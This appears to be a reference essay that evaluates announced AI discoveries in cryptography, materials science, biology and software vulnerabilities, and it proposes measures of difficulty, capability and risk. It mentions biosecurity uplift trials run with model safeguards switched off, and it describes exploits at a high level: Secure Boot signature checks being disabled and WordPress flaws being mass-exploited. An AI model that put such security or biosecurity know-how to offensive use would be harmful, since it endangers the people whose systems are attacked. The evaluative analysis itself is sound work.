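Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP in October that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September. The speed suggests that many were never very hard, at least for a patient solver. Church said that AI mostly brings persistence. Tomokiyo expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to work with.

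Too little text can make a cipher impossible to solve with confidence, however capable the solver is. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has about 2^88 possible keys. Ordinary English has around 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so a solver needs roughly 28 letters (88 / 3.2) before only one key is likely to give sensible English. With a shorter message or a more flexible cipher, several readings may fit equally well.

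Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that an Anthropic model had solved a 370-year-old cipher, two lines of numbers in a book from 1653, in 44 minutes. A reader soon posted a link to a document disputing the solution. The cipher's age and the model's speed do not help settle the dispute. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a proposed solution to a short cipher has to be judged by whether its decoding rules leave the solver room to choose the answer.

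### A search for the wrong phrase

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many internet connections, relies on a curve that everyone shares. For the US standard adopted in 2000, the National Security Agency supplied the numbers, called seeds, from which the curves were made, but did not explain them. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to create a secret weakness. People had made a serious effort to explain the seeds, but they were looking for the wrong thing.

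Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the usual account of the curves' origins, from the NSA employee Jerry Solinas. He remembered hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", which means using a function to turn the phrase into a number. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to whoever found the phrases. IT Security Locksmith (2023) tried huge numbers of English sentences with up to ten digits added, and came to doubt the story.

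It was wrong. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. For the widely used curve P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the generator's 1,842nd candidate.

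A person who guessed the method could have confirmed it in a matter of hours on an ordinary computer. The years 1997 and 1998 contain 63 million seconds. The published seed furthest along in its sequence was the 7,026th candidate, and each candidate takes 20 steps of the generator. Checking that many candidates for every second takes about nine trillion steps.

None of the sentences that the earlier searchers tried could have worked, so their effort is almost no evidence of how hard the right answer was to find. An unclaimed reward normally suggests that a task takes more effort than the money justifies, but this one went unclaimed for three years because its terms pointed people towards phrases. Claude may have benefited from not being told the story, and rerunning the test with the story included would show how much that mattered.

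The discovery reduced the suspicion that the curves hide a weakness, and it created no danger. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own program. He explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that the best-known theory of a hidden weakness requires about 2^70 possible seeds. Even if the NSA could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable candidates, it would have had only about 2^30 choices, roughly a trillion times too few. Practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before the discovery.

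### Famous ciphers and unnamed weaknesses

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that also test whether a target's fame tracks risk. One was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but it worked only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. The other significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. AES is by far the more famous target, but neither attack affected any system in use.

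The December findings were announced without a famous name, because the finders withheld it. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

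The statement adds that the weaknesses "have always existed". That is true of any mathematical fact, so it can't be evidence that they were hard to find. The time cryptographers spent studying the affected systems would indicate that, but estimating it requires knowing which systems they are.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, however, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. These statements can both be true, because an attacker who records encrypted messages now may be able to read them years later. That matters far more for a state secret than for a password that changes next month.

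The companies' actions are more informative than the labels. They have moved the replacement of their own cryptography up from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. This work is expensive, and they would have less reason to hurry if they thought the danger was remote, although quantum computers already gave them a reason to switch.

Restricting access lowers the risk only until someone else makes the same discovery. It isn't clear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third laboratory with a similar model could probably find them too. Otherwise, there are probably more that neither company has found.

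## Novelty, hit counts and validation in laboratory science

Announcements in biology, chemistry and materials science describe a discovery as novel or the first of its kind, or give the number of candidates found, but rarely mention age or severity. Novelty and candidate counts can be harder to check than a bug's age. A computer can confirm a crash in seconds, but researchers have to make a predicted compound to confirm that it exists.

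A laboratory claim can pass through four stages:

| Stage | What somebody has done | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | calculated that a compound should exist or a molecule should work | nobody can make it, or it is already known |
| Synthesis or assay | made it, or measured its effect in a laboratory test (an assay) | the measurement is wrong |
| Replication | repeated the result in another laboratory | the result is real but has no purpose |
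| Use | shown that it does a job better than what people already have | it costs too much or is unsafe |

The largest numbers come from prediction, because each extra candidate takes only computing time. For materials, the survey *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly distinguishes between computational candidates, completed syntheses and compounds whose identity an experiment has confirmed.

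### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystals and listed about 380,000 of them as stable. The accompanying paper called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

According to a 2025 feature in Nature, GNoME learned from a database of stability calculations, then estimated the stability of new crystals much faster than a full calculation could. DeepMind ran the full calculation on the most promising crystals and used the results to train GNoME further. In these calculations, a crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds that could form from the same atoms has lower energy.

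Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were credible, novel and useful at once. More than 18,000 of the 384,870 stable entries contain extremely scarce radioactive elements such as actinium, and another 23,529 contain other highly radioactive elements such as plutonium. Together they make up 11% of the list. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high-school students could see something wrong with another prediction, H2O11.

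Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to known structures. If fewer than 74% of the entries had such a match, the chance of matching all ten would be below 5%, so most of the list probably consists of variations on known structures. A variation can still be a new compound, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that the method had found a new composition in one of these families. But they didn't think a trivial extension of a known compound should count as novel.

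A more basic problem is that the calculation gives every atom a fixed place, as if the crystal were at absolute zero. In real crystals, similar elements often swap places at random, and heat favours this disorder. If two equally common elements mix at random over a set of positions, the crystal's free energy falls by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 1,000 °C that is 76 millielectronvolts (meV) per position, or 38 meV per atom if half the atoms are in those positions. Many predictions of stability have smaller margins. Nature reports that a model trained on measured crystals predicted that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in reality.

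DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. It told Nature that other researchers had independently made more than 700 of the predicted compounds, and that GNoME had helped guide the synthesis of several new caesium compounds that might be useful in optoelectronics. The 700 compounds show that some predictions were right, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how many attempts failed. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author who has since left DeepMind, accepts that many of the predicted compounds will turn out to be disordered and describes the tool as a signpost to candidates worth investigating, which is easier to defend than the paper's claim.

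### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A paper published alongside GNoME's described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its software learned recipes from tens of thousands of published papers, and robots used them to make compounds that calculations had predicted. The system identified each product by X-ray diffraction, which uses the pattern of scattered X-rays to work out how the atoms are arranged. If the target hadn't formed, the system adjusted the recipe. Chemistry World reports that A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and produced 41 of its 58 targets, or 71%. That is about six experiments per target.

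Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds, which chemists had already made, and that most of the rest were also in the literature. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, replied in *Nature* that A-Lab had made what it claimed, and that researchers typically count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

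In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to the A-Lab paper. It removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four that X-ray diffraction alone could not confirm, which left 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They also explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The correction withdraws the claim that the 41 compounds were all new to science, but it keeps most of the claim that a robotic system can plan a synthesis, check the result and try again.

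### Three success rates from the same 34 samples

Later tests show how much a success rate depends on what counts as a success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. Their results support at least three success rates:

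| What counts as success | Successes | Share of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted ordered structure formed, and nobody had reported the compound before | 3 | 9% |
| A predicted structure formed, whether or not it was known | 6 | 18% |
| A predicted structure or a disordered version of it formed | 16 | 47% |

A-Lab's definition is close to the third, and Di Gianluca and colleagues use the first. One of their failures, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, shows the effect of disorder. In one database, its energy is 12 meV per atom below that of competing compounds, much less than the 38 meV that random mixing of the molybdenum and iridium could contribute at 1,000 °C. The two metals did mix, and the predicted order was absent.

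A quick filter would have avoided many of the failures. An existing model estimates from a compound's formula how likely the compound is to be disordered. Its estimate was 20% or less for each of the three new compounds, and no compound with an estimate above 50% formed the predicted structure.

Novelty was difficult to check even for a team trying to be strict. Di Gianluca and colleagues used the databases to exclude known compounds, but a later literature search found three of their products in older papers. One of the three was in the standard catalogue of known crystals, while another database still labelled it "theoretical". Thomas Bloom's list of open Erdős problems had similar gaps.

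Success rates also vary with the choice of target. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite a search by Gautier's team within one well-understood chemical family, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed. Another team tried to make 15 predicted sulphides and selenides and made none. In a third project, Montoya and colleagues chose six finalists from AI predictions and found one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen, according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University science magazine. The crystal was a real discovery, but it can't count as a correct prediction because, as Di Gianluca and colleagues note, the calculations had predicted something else.

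### An enzyme system that two groups may have found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent spotted a pattern of repeated DNA by eye, which led to the enzymes. The system's function was still unknown in early October.

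The resemblance to CRISPR doesn't show that the new system will be useful. Biologists first described CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but didn't demonstrate their role in defence until 2007 or adapt the system to cut chosen DNA until 2012.

The size of the search doesn't show how hard the discovery was. If all 950 agents ran the whole time, they worked for about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work for one person. But the agent that spotted the repeats might have done so in the first hour, and a search with 50 agents might also have found them.

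Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had challenged the claim's novelty. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

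Anthropic could not have found an unpublished result by searching the literature, so it may have believed in good faith that the system was new. If Mestre is right, the Copenhagen group still found it first. The overlap would then make the finding more credible, provided that the two groups reached it independently.

Credit is harder to settle. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, it rules out two ways the Copenhagen work could have influenced the search, but the agents' instructions could still have contained most of the idea. An agent told to look for repeats near unfamiliar enzymes in viral DNA has a much narrower task than one told to find something interesting. In the security tests, similar hints helped small models find flaws they might otherwise have missed. Anthropic could publish the instructions and their dates, then repeat the search with any hints removed. Dated records from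 Copenhagen would show what that team knew and when.

### Proteins that bind to five targets

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five target proteins. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

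*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compared OpenAI's rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's rate is about 8% to 15%. But the two figures come from different experiments, and some proteins are much easier to bind than others.

A Japanese site gives the number of hits for each target in oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). The last column below assumes that Onava tested the same number of designs, about 64, against each one:

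| Target | Designs that bound | Approximate hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 | 28% |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 12% |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 8% |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 5% |
| TrkA | 1 | 2% |

On that assumption, OpenAI could have reported 28% by testing only IL-17A, well above RFdiffusion's 19%, or 2% by testing only TrkA. As with baseline comparisons in security, a fair test would keep the targets, the number of attempts and the laboratory the same. It would also use the same specialised model to choose candidates, because a good filter can raise the hit rate of a mediocre designer.

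"Binding across five targets" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because for TrkA it rests on one design. If the assay wrongly reported binding for 1% of designs that don't bind, testing 64 such designs would have a 47% chance of producing at least one apparent hit. A repeat measurement would help rule out a false positive.

The second test had much higher binding rates but started from antibodies that already worked. The models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. They also rewrote parts of five therapeutic antibodies, and 179 of 272 versions (66%) still bound. Judging those rates would require knowing how often a simple method works when it changes the same number of amino acids.

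In a computer-based test of designing proteins around a fixed feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Both systems had the same task, but the results are predictions. GPT-6.2, whose designs went to the laboratory, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI acknowledged that memorised data might have affected some benchmarks.

OpenAI's main claim was that a general-purpose model could do this kind of work, which can be true even if RFdiffusion does it better. The difference in hit rates would hardly matter to some users. A laboratory that tests 20 designs has a 90% chance of at least one hit if the hit rate is 10.9%, and just over 98% if it is 19%. Neither rate measures how many designs would become medicines, because a drug must also be stable and safe and have the right effect in the body.

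### Whether AI helps a novice in the laboratory

A protein that binds to its target shows what an AI company can do with a specialist laboratory. What an untrained person can do only with a model's help matters more for judging risk, and measuring that requires a control group.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had chosen their main measure in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used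 AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This doesn't rule out a benefit from AI, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the true success rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

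Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned that analysis only after seeing that few people had completed the tasks. Active Site, which ran the trial, concluded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect was unlikely.

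An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared novices with and without a reasoning model. It had only ten participants, five in each group, so a result of five successes to two would not have been statistically significant.

Models help novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and beat experts on three of four tests. The study randomly assigned only some of its 57 participants. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

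In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus compared with a group that used the internet. Transformer's article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds and probabilities are different. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the share. AISI checked a selection of plans in a laboratory, which shows that those plans can work, but not that the people who wrote them could carry them out.

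| Study | What participants did | AI compared with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | answered questions and solved problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AISI | wrote a laboratory plan | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
| Hong and colleagues | did the laboratory work | 5.2% completed it, against 6.6% |

One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which text can't easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that wrong advice also contributed. They reread conversations and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial, concentrating on a step in which participants chose materials before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But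 many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people reached the practical step with a plan that could have worked, so up to 41% of them finished.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they identified. The trial's result therefore applies to models more than a year old, and a repeat with current models could find a larger effect. Both laboratory trials recruited only novices. A trained biologist would have less trouble with the practical work and might be better at noticing bad advice, so we can't infer from these results how much AI would help one.

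## A better set of measures for AI discoveries

People who announce AI discoveries could report numbers that bear directly on difficulty, capability and risk, instead of the bug's age and severity label. The 11 measures below, and four equivalents for laboratory science, are this reference's proposal, and no agency or company has adopted them as a set. A finder who lacks a number should write "unknown", because readers tend to fill in a blank by guessing from the bug's age or the target's fame.

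The three groups should never be combined into one score. If each were marked out of ten, a subtle flaw in an abandoned video game might get 9 for difficulty, 8 for capability and 1 for risk, while an obvious flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps might get 1, 3 and 9. The game flaw would have the higher total, 18 to 13, but the pump flaw would be more urgent to fix. A total also requires a value for every unknown, and any value, including zero, would be a guess.

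### Measuring difficulty

| Measure | Formula or counting rule | Data needed | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented search effort | for each method, days or runs spent on the component since the flaw appeared, with tools able to detect it | audit records, fuzzing logs, release dates | count work on the whole project |
| Independent rediscovery | flaws on the finder's list that others also found within a stated period ÷ all flaws on the list | discovery dates from both sides | hide duplicates, or count a colleague who had a hint |

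Counting a tool's runs only if it could have detected the flaw may exclude a lot of work. The security company Intruder used AI to find a flaw in the WordPress plugin Creative Mail that let an attacker read a site's database. Intruder reports that a mistake had hidden the cause from the developer's own code-analysis tool. That tool's runs therefore don't count, no matter how many there were.

Search effort should also be reported with a date, because it can change quickly. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress sites, says in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that the share of vulnerability reports whose submitters mentioned using AI rose from 16% to about 66%, and that the number of reports had grown by 453% since October 2025. If valid discoveries grew as fast, a plugin flaw that once had a 10% chance of being discovered within a year would now have a 44%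 chance. Going unnoticed for all of 2026 is therefore better evidence that a flaw is hard to find than going unnoticed for all of 2016.

TechInformed reports that another researcher independently found the flaw in Creative Mail, a plugin with more than 300,000 users. We can't calculate a duplicate rate from this one case, because nobody has published how many of Intruder's other findings were duplicates. A low rate would also mean little without the record of search effort.

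For an open mathematical problem, published attempts and partial results take the place of audit records.

### Measuring capability

| Measure | Formula or counting rule | Data needed | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per confirmed finding | (all model costs + staff costs) ÷ distinct findings that outsiders confirmed | bills and working hours, including failed runs | report only the run that succeeded |
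| Share confirmed by outsiders | reports confirmed ÷ reports reviewed, in a random sample of all output | unfiltered reports and reviewers' verdicts | send reviewers only the best reports |
| Recall on a frozen snapshot | flaws the system found ÷ all flaws known to be in that version when the test ends | a hash of the full list of findings, then a wait | report everything as a flaw |
| Gap to the best widely available system | findings by the new system − findings by the public one, on the same code and budget | both systems' full results | set up the public system badly |

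"Distinct" means that findings with the same underlying cause count once, even if the system exploited that cause 100 times.

Finders can easily understate costs without writing anything false. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes an AI system that found more than 300 critical flaws in WordPress plugins in 72 hours. Steven Yu of the security company TrendAI put the average cost at about $20 per flaw, based on the models' token use, which comes to roughly $6,000 in total. But researchers also checked every finding by hand. If each check took an hour at $60, the full cost was about $80 per flaw, most of it labour.

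Yu warned that one can't pick any WordPress site and find a flaw in it for $20. Suppose a scan costs $1 per plugin, and one plugin in 20 has a flaw that the system can find. Each finding then costs $20 on average, but someone interested in one particular plugin has a 95% chance of finding nothing, however often they repeat the scan. A finder should therefore report how many targets the system searched.

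Even the cost of one successful search can be unclear. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) puts the cost of finding the WordPress flaws of the same name at about $25 of computing over roughly ten hours. CyberInsider explains that the $25 is the share of a $200 subscription that the search used, so someone who subscribed only for this search would have paid $200.

A finder should give both the share of its reports that outsiders confirm as real problems and the share they confirm as vulnerabilities, because the two can differ widely. Curl's maintainers found a real problem in 91% of the reports in their November batch, but a vulnerability in only 11%.

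Finders have little reason to announce what their systems missed. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, discussed on its podcast a Linux flaw called Bad Epoll that Claude Mythos had failed to find. One miss is no more informative than one success, so recall, the share of flaws a system finds, needs to be measured on a whole set of flaws and reported with the share of the system's findings that were confirmed.

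A comparison of two systems is more informative if it includes how many flaws both found. Suppose a new system and a public one each get a $10,000 budget. The new one finds 30 flaws and the public one finds 22, with 18 found by both. The new system leads by eight, but it found 12 flaws that the public one missed, and the public one found four that the new one missed. To keep the comparison fair, somebody who wants the public system to do well should set it up.

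### Measuring risk

| Measure | Formula or counting rule | Data needed | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit conversion rate | flaws with a working exploit ÷ flaws attempted, with normal defences on | a list of flaws fixed before the first attempt | discard the hard flaws first |
| Exposed systems | installations × share on a vulnerable version × share of those that an attacker can reach | download counts, version statistics, internet scans | quote installations alone |
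| Time to patch | median days from report to fix, then days until half the exposed systems have it | dates from finders and maintainers, version statistics | leave out flaws that are still open |
| Estimated chance of attack | probability over a stated period, with its source and date | EPSS, exploitation records | choose the most convenient date |
| Months until open models match | date an open-weight model gets the same result − date of the discovery | a preserved test with secret answers | give the open model extra hints, or too small a budget |

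The number of installations can greatly exceed the number of exposed systems. Wordfence's *200,000 WordPress Sites at Risk from Critical Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in Burst Statistics, a plugin with more than 200,000 installations. A programmer introduced the flaw on 23 April 2026, and Wordfence's AI system, PRISM, found it on 8 May. A fix came out 19 days after the flaw was introduced. Only versions 3.4.0 to 3.4.1.1 were vulnerable, so a site last updated in March was safe from it. The 200,000 figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the number of exposed sites than to an estimate of it.

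Measuring time to patch only for fixed flaws makes patching look faster than it is. On 25 December 2024, Maxim Suhanov privately reported several flaws in EDK II, the firmware code in which Google and Anthropic later found the 18-year-old flaw. He wrote 520 days later, in *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II* (Suhanov, 2026), that he knew of no fixes. If a project fixes three flaws in 30, 60 and 90 days and leaves two others open for 520 days, the median time is 60 days without the open flaws and 90 days with them.

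A fix in the source code may also take a long time to reach the machines that need it. Google found the 18-year-old EDK II flaw in May 2026, and the code fix arrived on 15 October, 137 to 167 days later. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) dates the server maker HPE's corrected firmware to 11 to 13 November, about four weeks after the code fix. Other manufacturers were still preparing theirs in December.

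Attackers can move much faster than that. According to The Next Web's *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress flaws, and AI found the way in*, attacks on wp2shell began within hours of the fix.

An estimated chance of attack needs a date because it changes. GCVE's *Un-verified kernel bypass Secure Boot mechanism in direct boot mode* (2025) lists a different EDK II flaw with an EPSS estimate, dated 5 September, of a 0.77% chance of attack in the next 30 days. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2296 (GCVE-0-2025-2296)* (2025) shows that the estimate was 0.87% by 28 November. At a steady 0.87% per 30 days, the chance over a year would be about 10%. These estimates cover an attempted attack anywhere, so multiplying them by the number of exposed systems wouldn't give the expected number of victims.

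For the same reason, a finder who reports that there have been no attacks should also report how long the flaw has been public. Garrity's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* puts the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

The wait for an open model can be measured only in hindsight. Until then, a finder can give a range based on the recent lag, such as the four to seven months AISI estimated for cybersecurity in July. Testers also need to keep some comparable flaws secret so that later models can't have read about them.

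### Equivalents for laboratory science

| Measure | Formula or counting rule | Data needed | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search before the claim | results announced as new that outsiders later find in earlier work ÷ all results announced as new | a dated record of databases, search terms and experts consulted | search under one name when the field uses several |
| Hit rate against a baseline | AI's hit rate − baseline's hit rate, with the same targets, assay and number of attempts | the result for every candidate | choose easy targets |
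| Level of validation | number of results predicted, made or measured, repeated elsewhere, and in use | laboratory records | call every prediction a discovery |
| Measured help to a novice | success rate with AI ÷ success rate with the same tools but no AI | a randomised trial of the real task | test written plans instead of laboratory work |

These comparisons need more data than most announcements include. OpenAI's protein designs had a hit rate of 10.9%, compared with 19% in an earlier paper on the specialised model RFdiffusion. If those were the true rates on the same targets, a trial would need about 300 designs from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's laboratory partner tested 322 designs, so testing a similar number from RFdiffusion for a fair comparison would have roughly doubled the work.

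Measuring how much AI helps novices takes more participants than any trial has had so far. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of participants without AI completed the core tasks. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and theirs had groups of 77 and 76.

### What existing schemes already cover

Two security schemes cover part of the risk group. CERT/CC helped develop one of them, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score to determine which flaws to patch first. In CISA's version, analysts assess whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether it gives partial or total control, and how much the system matters to the organisation's work and the public's well-being. Their answers lead to one of four decisions,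 ranging from "track" to "act".

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-3770* (2025), a page on a third EDK II flaw, shows why it helps to keep such answers separate. CVSS rates the flaw 7.0, or high, because it can give an attacker total control. The SSVC entries list no known exploitation and no way to automate the attack, and EPSS puts the chance of attack within 30 days at 0.03%. Averaging these values would hide both how bad a successful attack could be and how unlikely one is.

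CISA's patching directive, issued on 10 June (CISA, 2026), applies a similar method to US federal agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, lists the directive's four factors as public exposure, known exploitation, automatability and technical impact. Tenable, a security company, counts 16 tiers in the directive, the number four yes-or-no questions would produce. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw if the answer to all four is yes, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). They have until 7 December, 180 days after the directive's release, to start meeting the deadlines.

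The 18-year-old EDK II flaw would probably get only one yes, for technical impact. Attackers have to be on the machine's network and know its exact firmware to take control, and CISA hasn't listed the flaw as exploited. The directive would therefore give an agency more than three days to fix it, despite its severity score of 9.5.

Neither scheme accounts for how hard a flaw was to find, nor should it, since difficulty doesn't affect when to patch. Both also leave out the number of exposed systems worldwide and the time until open models can match a discovery. A government needs those figures to decide how to respond to a new model, though an agency patching its own servers can manage without them.

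Reporting rules for AI evaluations cover more of the capability group. STREAM, a standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, began with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who follow it report how they built and scored a test, how they tried to get the model's best performance, and how the model's performance compared with that of humans. Discovery claims need further rules because the finder chooses the targets, whereas a test's questions are set in advance. Without a record of everything the system searched, outsiders can't work out how many attempts failed.

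### Four claims on the same scale

The table applies the 11 measures to four discoveries. WPIDE is the WordPress plugin in which a reporter with no coding experience found a flaw. "Unknown" means neither the finder nor the coverage discussed in earlier sections gives enough information.

| Measure | OpenBSD flaw | EDK II flaw | WPIDE flaw | CRISPR-like system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search effort | unknown | four revisions, audits and fuzzing; hours unknown | unknown | unknown |
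| Rediscovery | none known | Google in May, Anthropic in September | none known | disputed |
| Cost per confirmed finding | about $330–$560 in model costs; outside confirmation unclear | unknown | free models and six hours of work; other searches not counted | unknown |
| Share confirmed by outsiders | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Recall | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Gap to public systems | disputed | unknown | none, because the models were public | unknown |
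| Exploit conversion | a crash, no takeover | takeover in Google's laboratory | unknown | not applicable |
| Exposed systems | unknown | machines that start over a network; number unknown | some of more than 40,000 sites | not applicable |
| Time to patch | fixed before the announcement; days unknown | 137–167 days to the code fix; many servers still waiting | unknown | not applicable |
| Chance of attack | unknown | no known attacks after six weeks; probability unknown | unknown | not applicable |
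| Months until open models match | unknown; one found the core with hints | unknown | unknown; free models sufficed | unknown |

Outside confirmation and recall are unknown for all four claims. Both describe how a system performs across many attempts, and an announcement about one discovery doesn't need to include them. Anthropic has published a confirmation rate for its wider programme, but that rate doesn't show how many reports from these particular searches were right.

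The CRISPR-like system does no better on the science measures. Its function was unknown, so it had not reached the stage of use, and a literature search would have missed the unpublished work from Copenhagen. Nobody has reported a baseline search with fewer agents or an older model.

### Impressive discoveries and dangerous ones

The discoveries fall in a different order if one ranks them by risk instead of by how impressive their announcements sound:

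| Place | By impressiveness | By risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenBSD flaw | EDK II flaw |
| 2 | CRISPR-like system | WPIDE flaw |
| 3 | EDK II flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
| 4 | WPIDE flaw | CRISPR-like system |

The ranking by impressiveness reflects how the discoveries sound in headlines. The OpenBSD flaw is the oldest and was found in a target known for its security. The CRISPR-like system involved 950 agents and has a famous relative. The WPIDE flaw involved only a beginner and an obscure plugin.

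The EDK II flaw ranks first for risk because of what an attacker gains and how long the repair takes. Secure Boot stops a machine from starting unapproved software. The Hacker News reported that Google's researchers used the flaw to switch off the firmware's signature checks and start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot still appeared to be on. ThreatRoundup reported exploit code in three public repositories. The short attack window lowers the risk, but data centres restart machines often.

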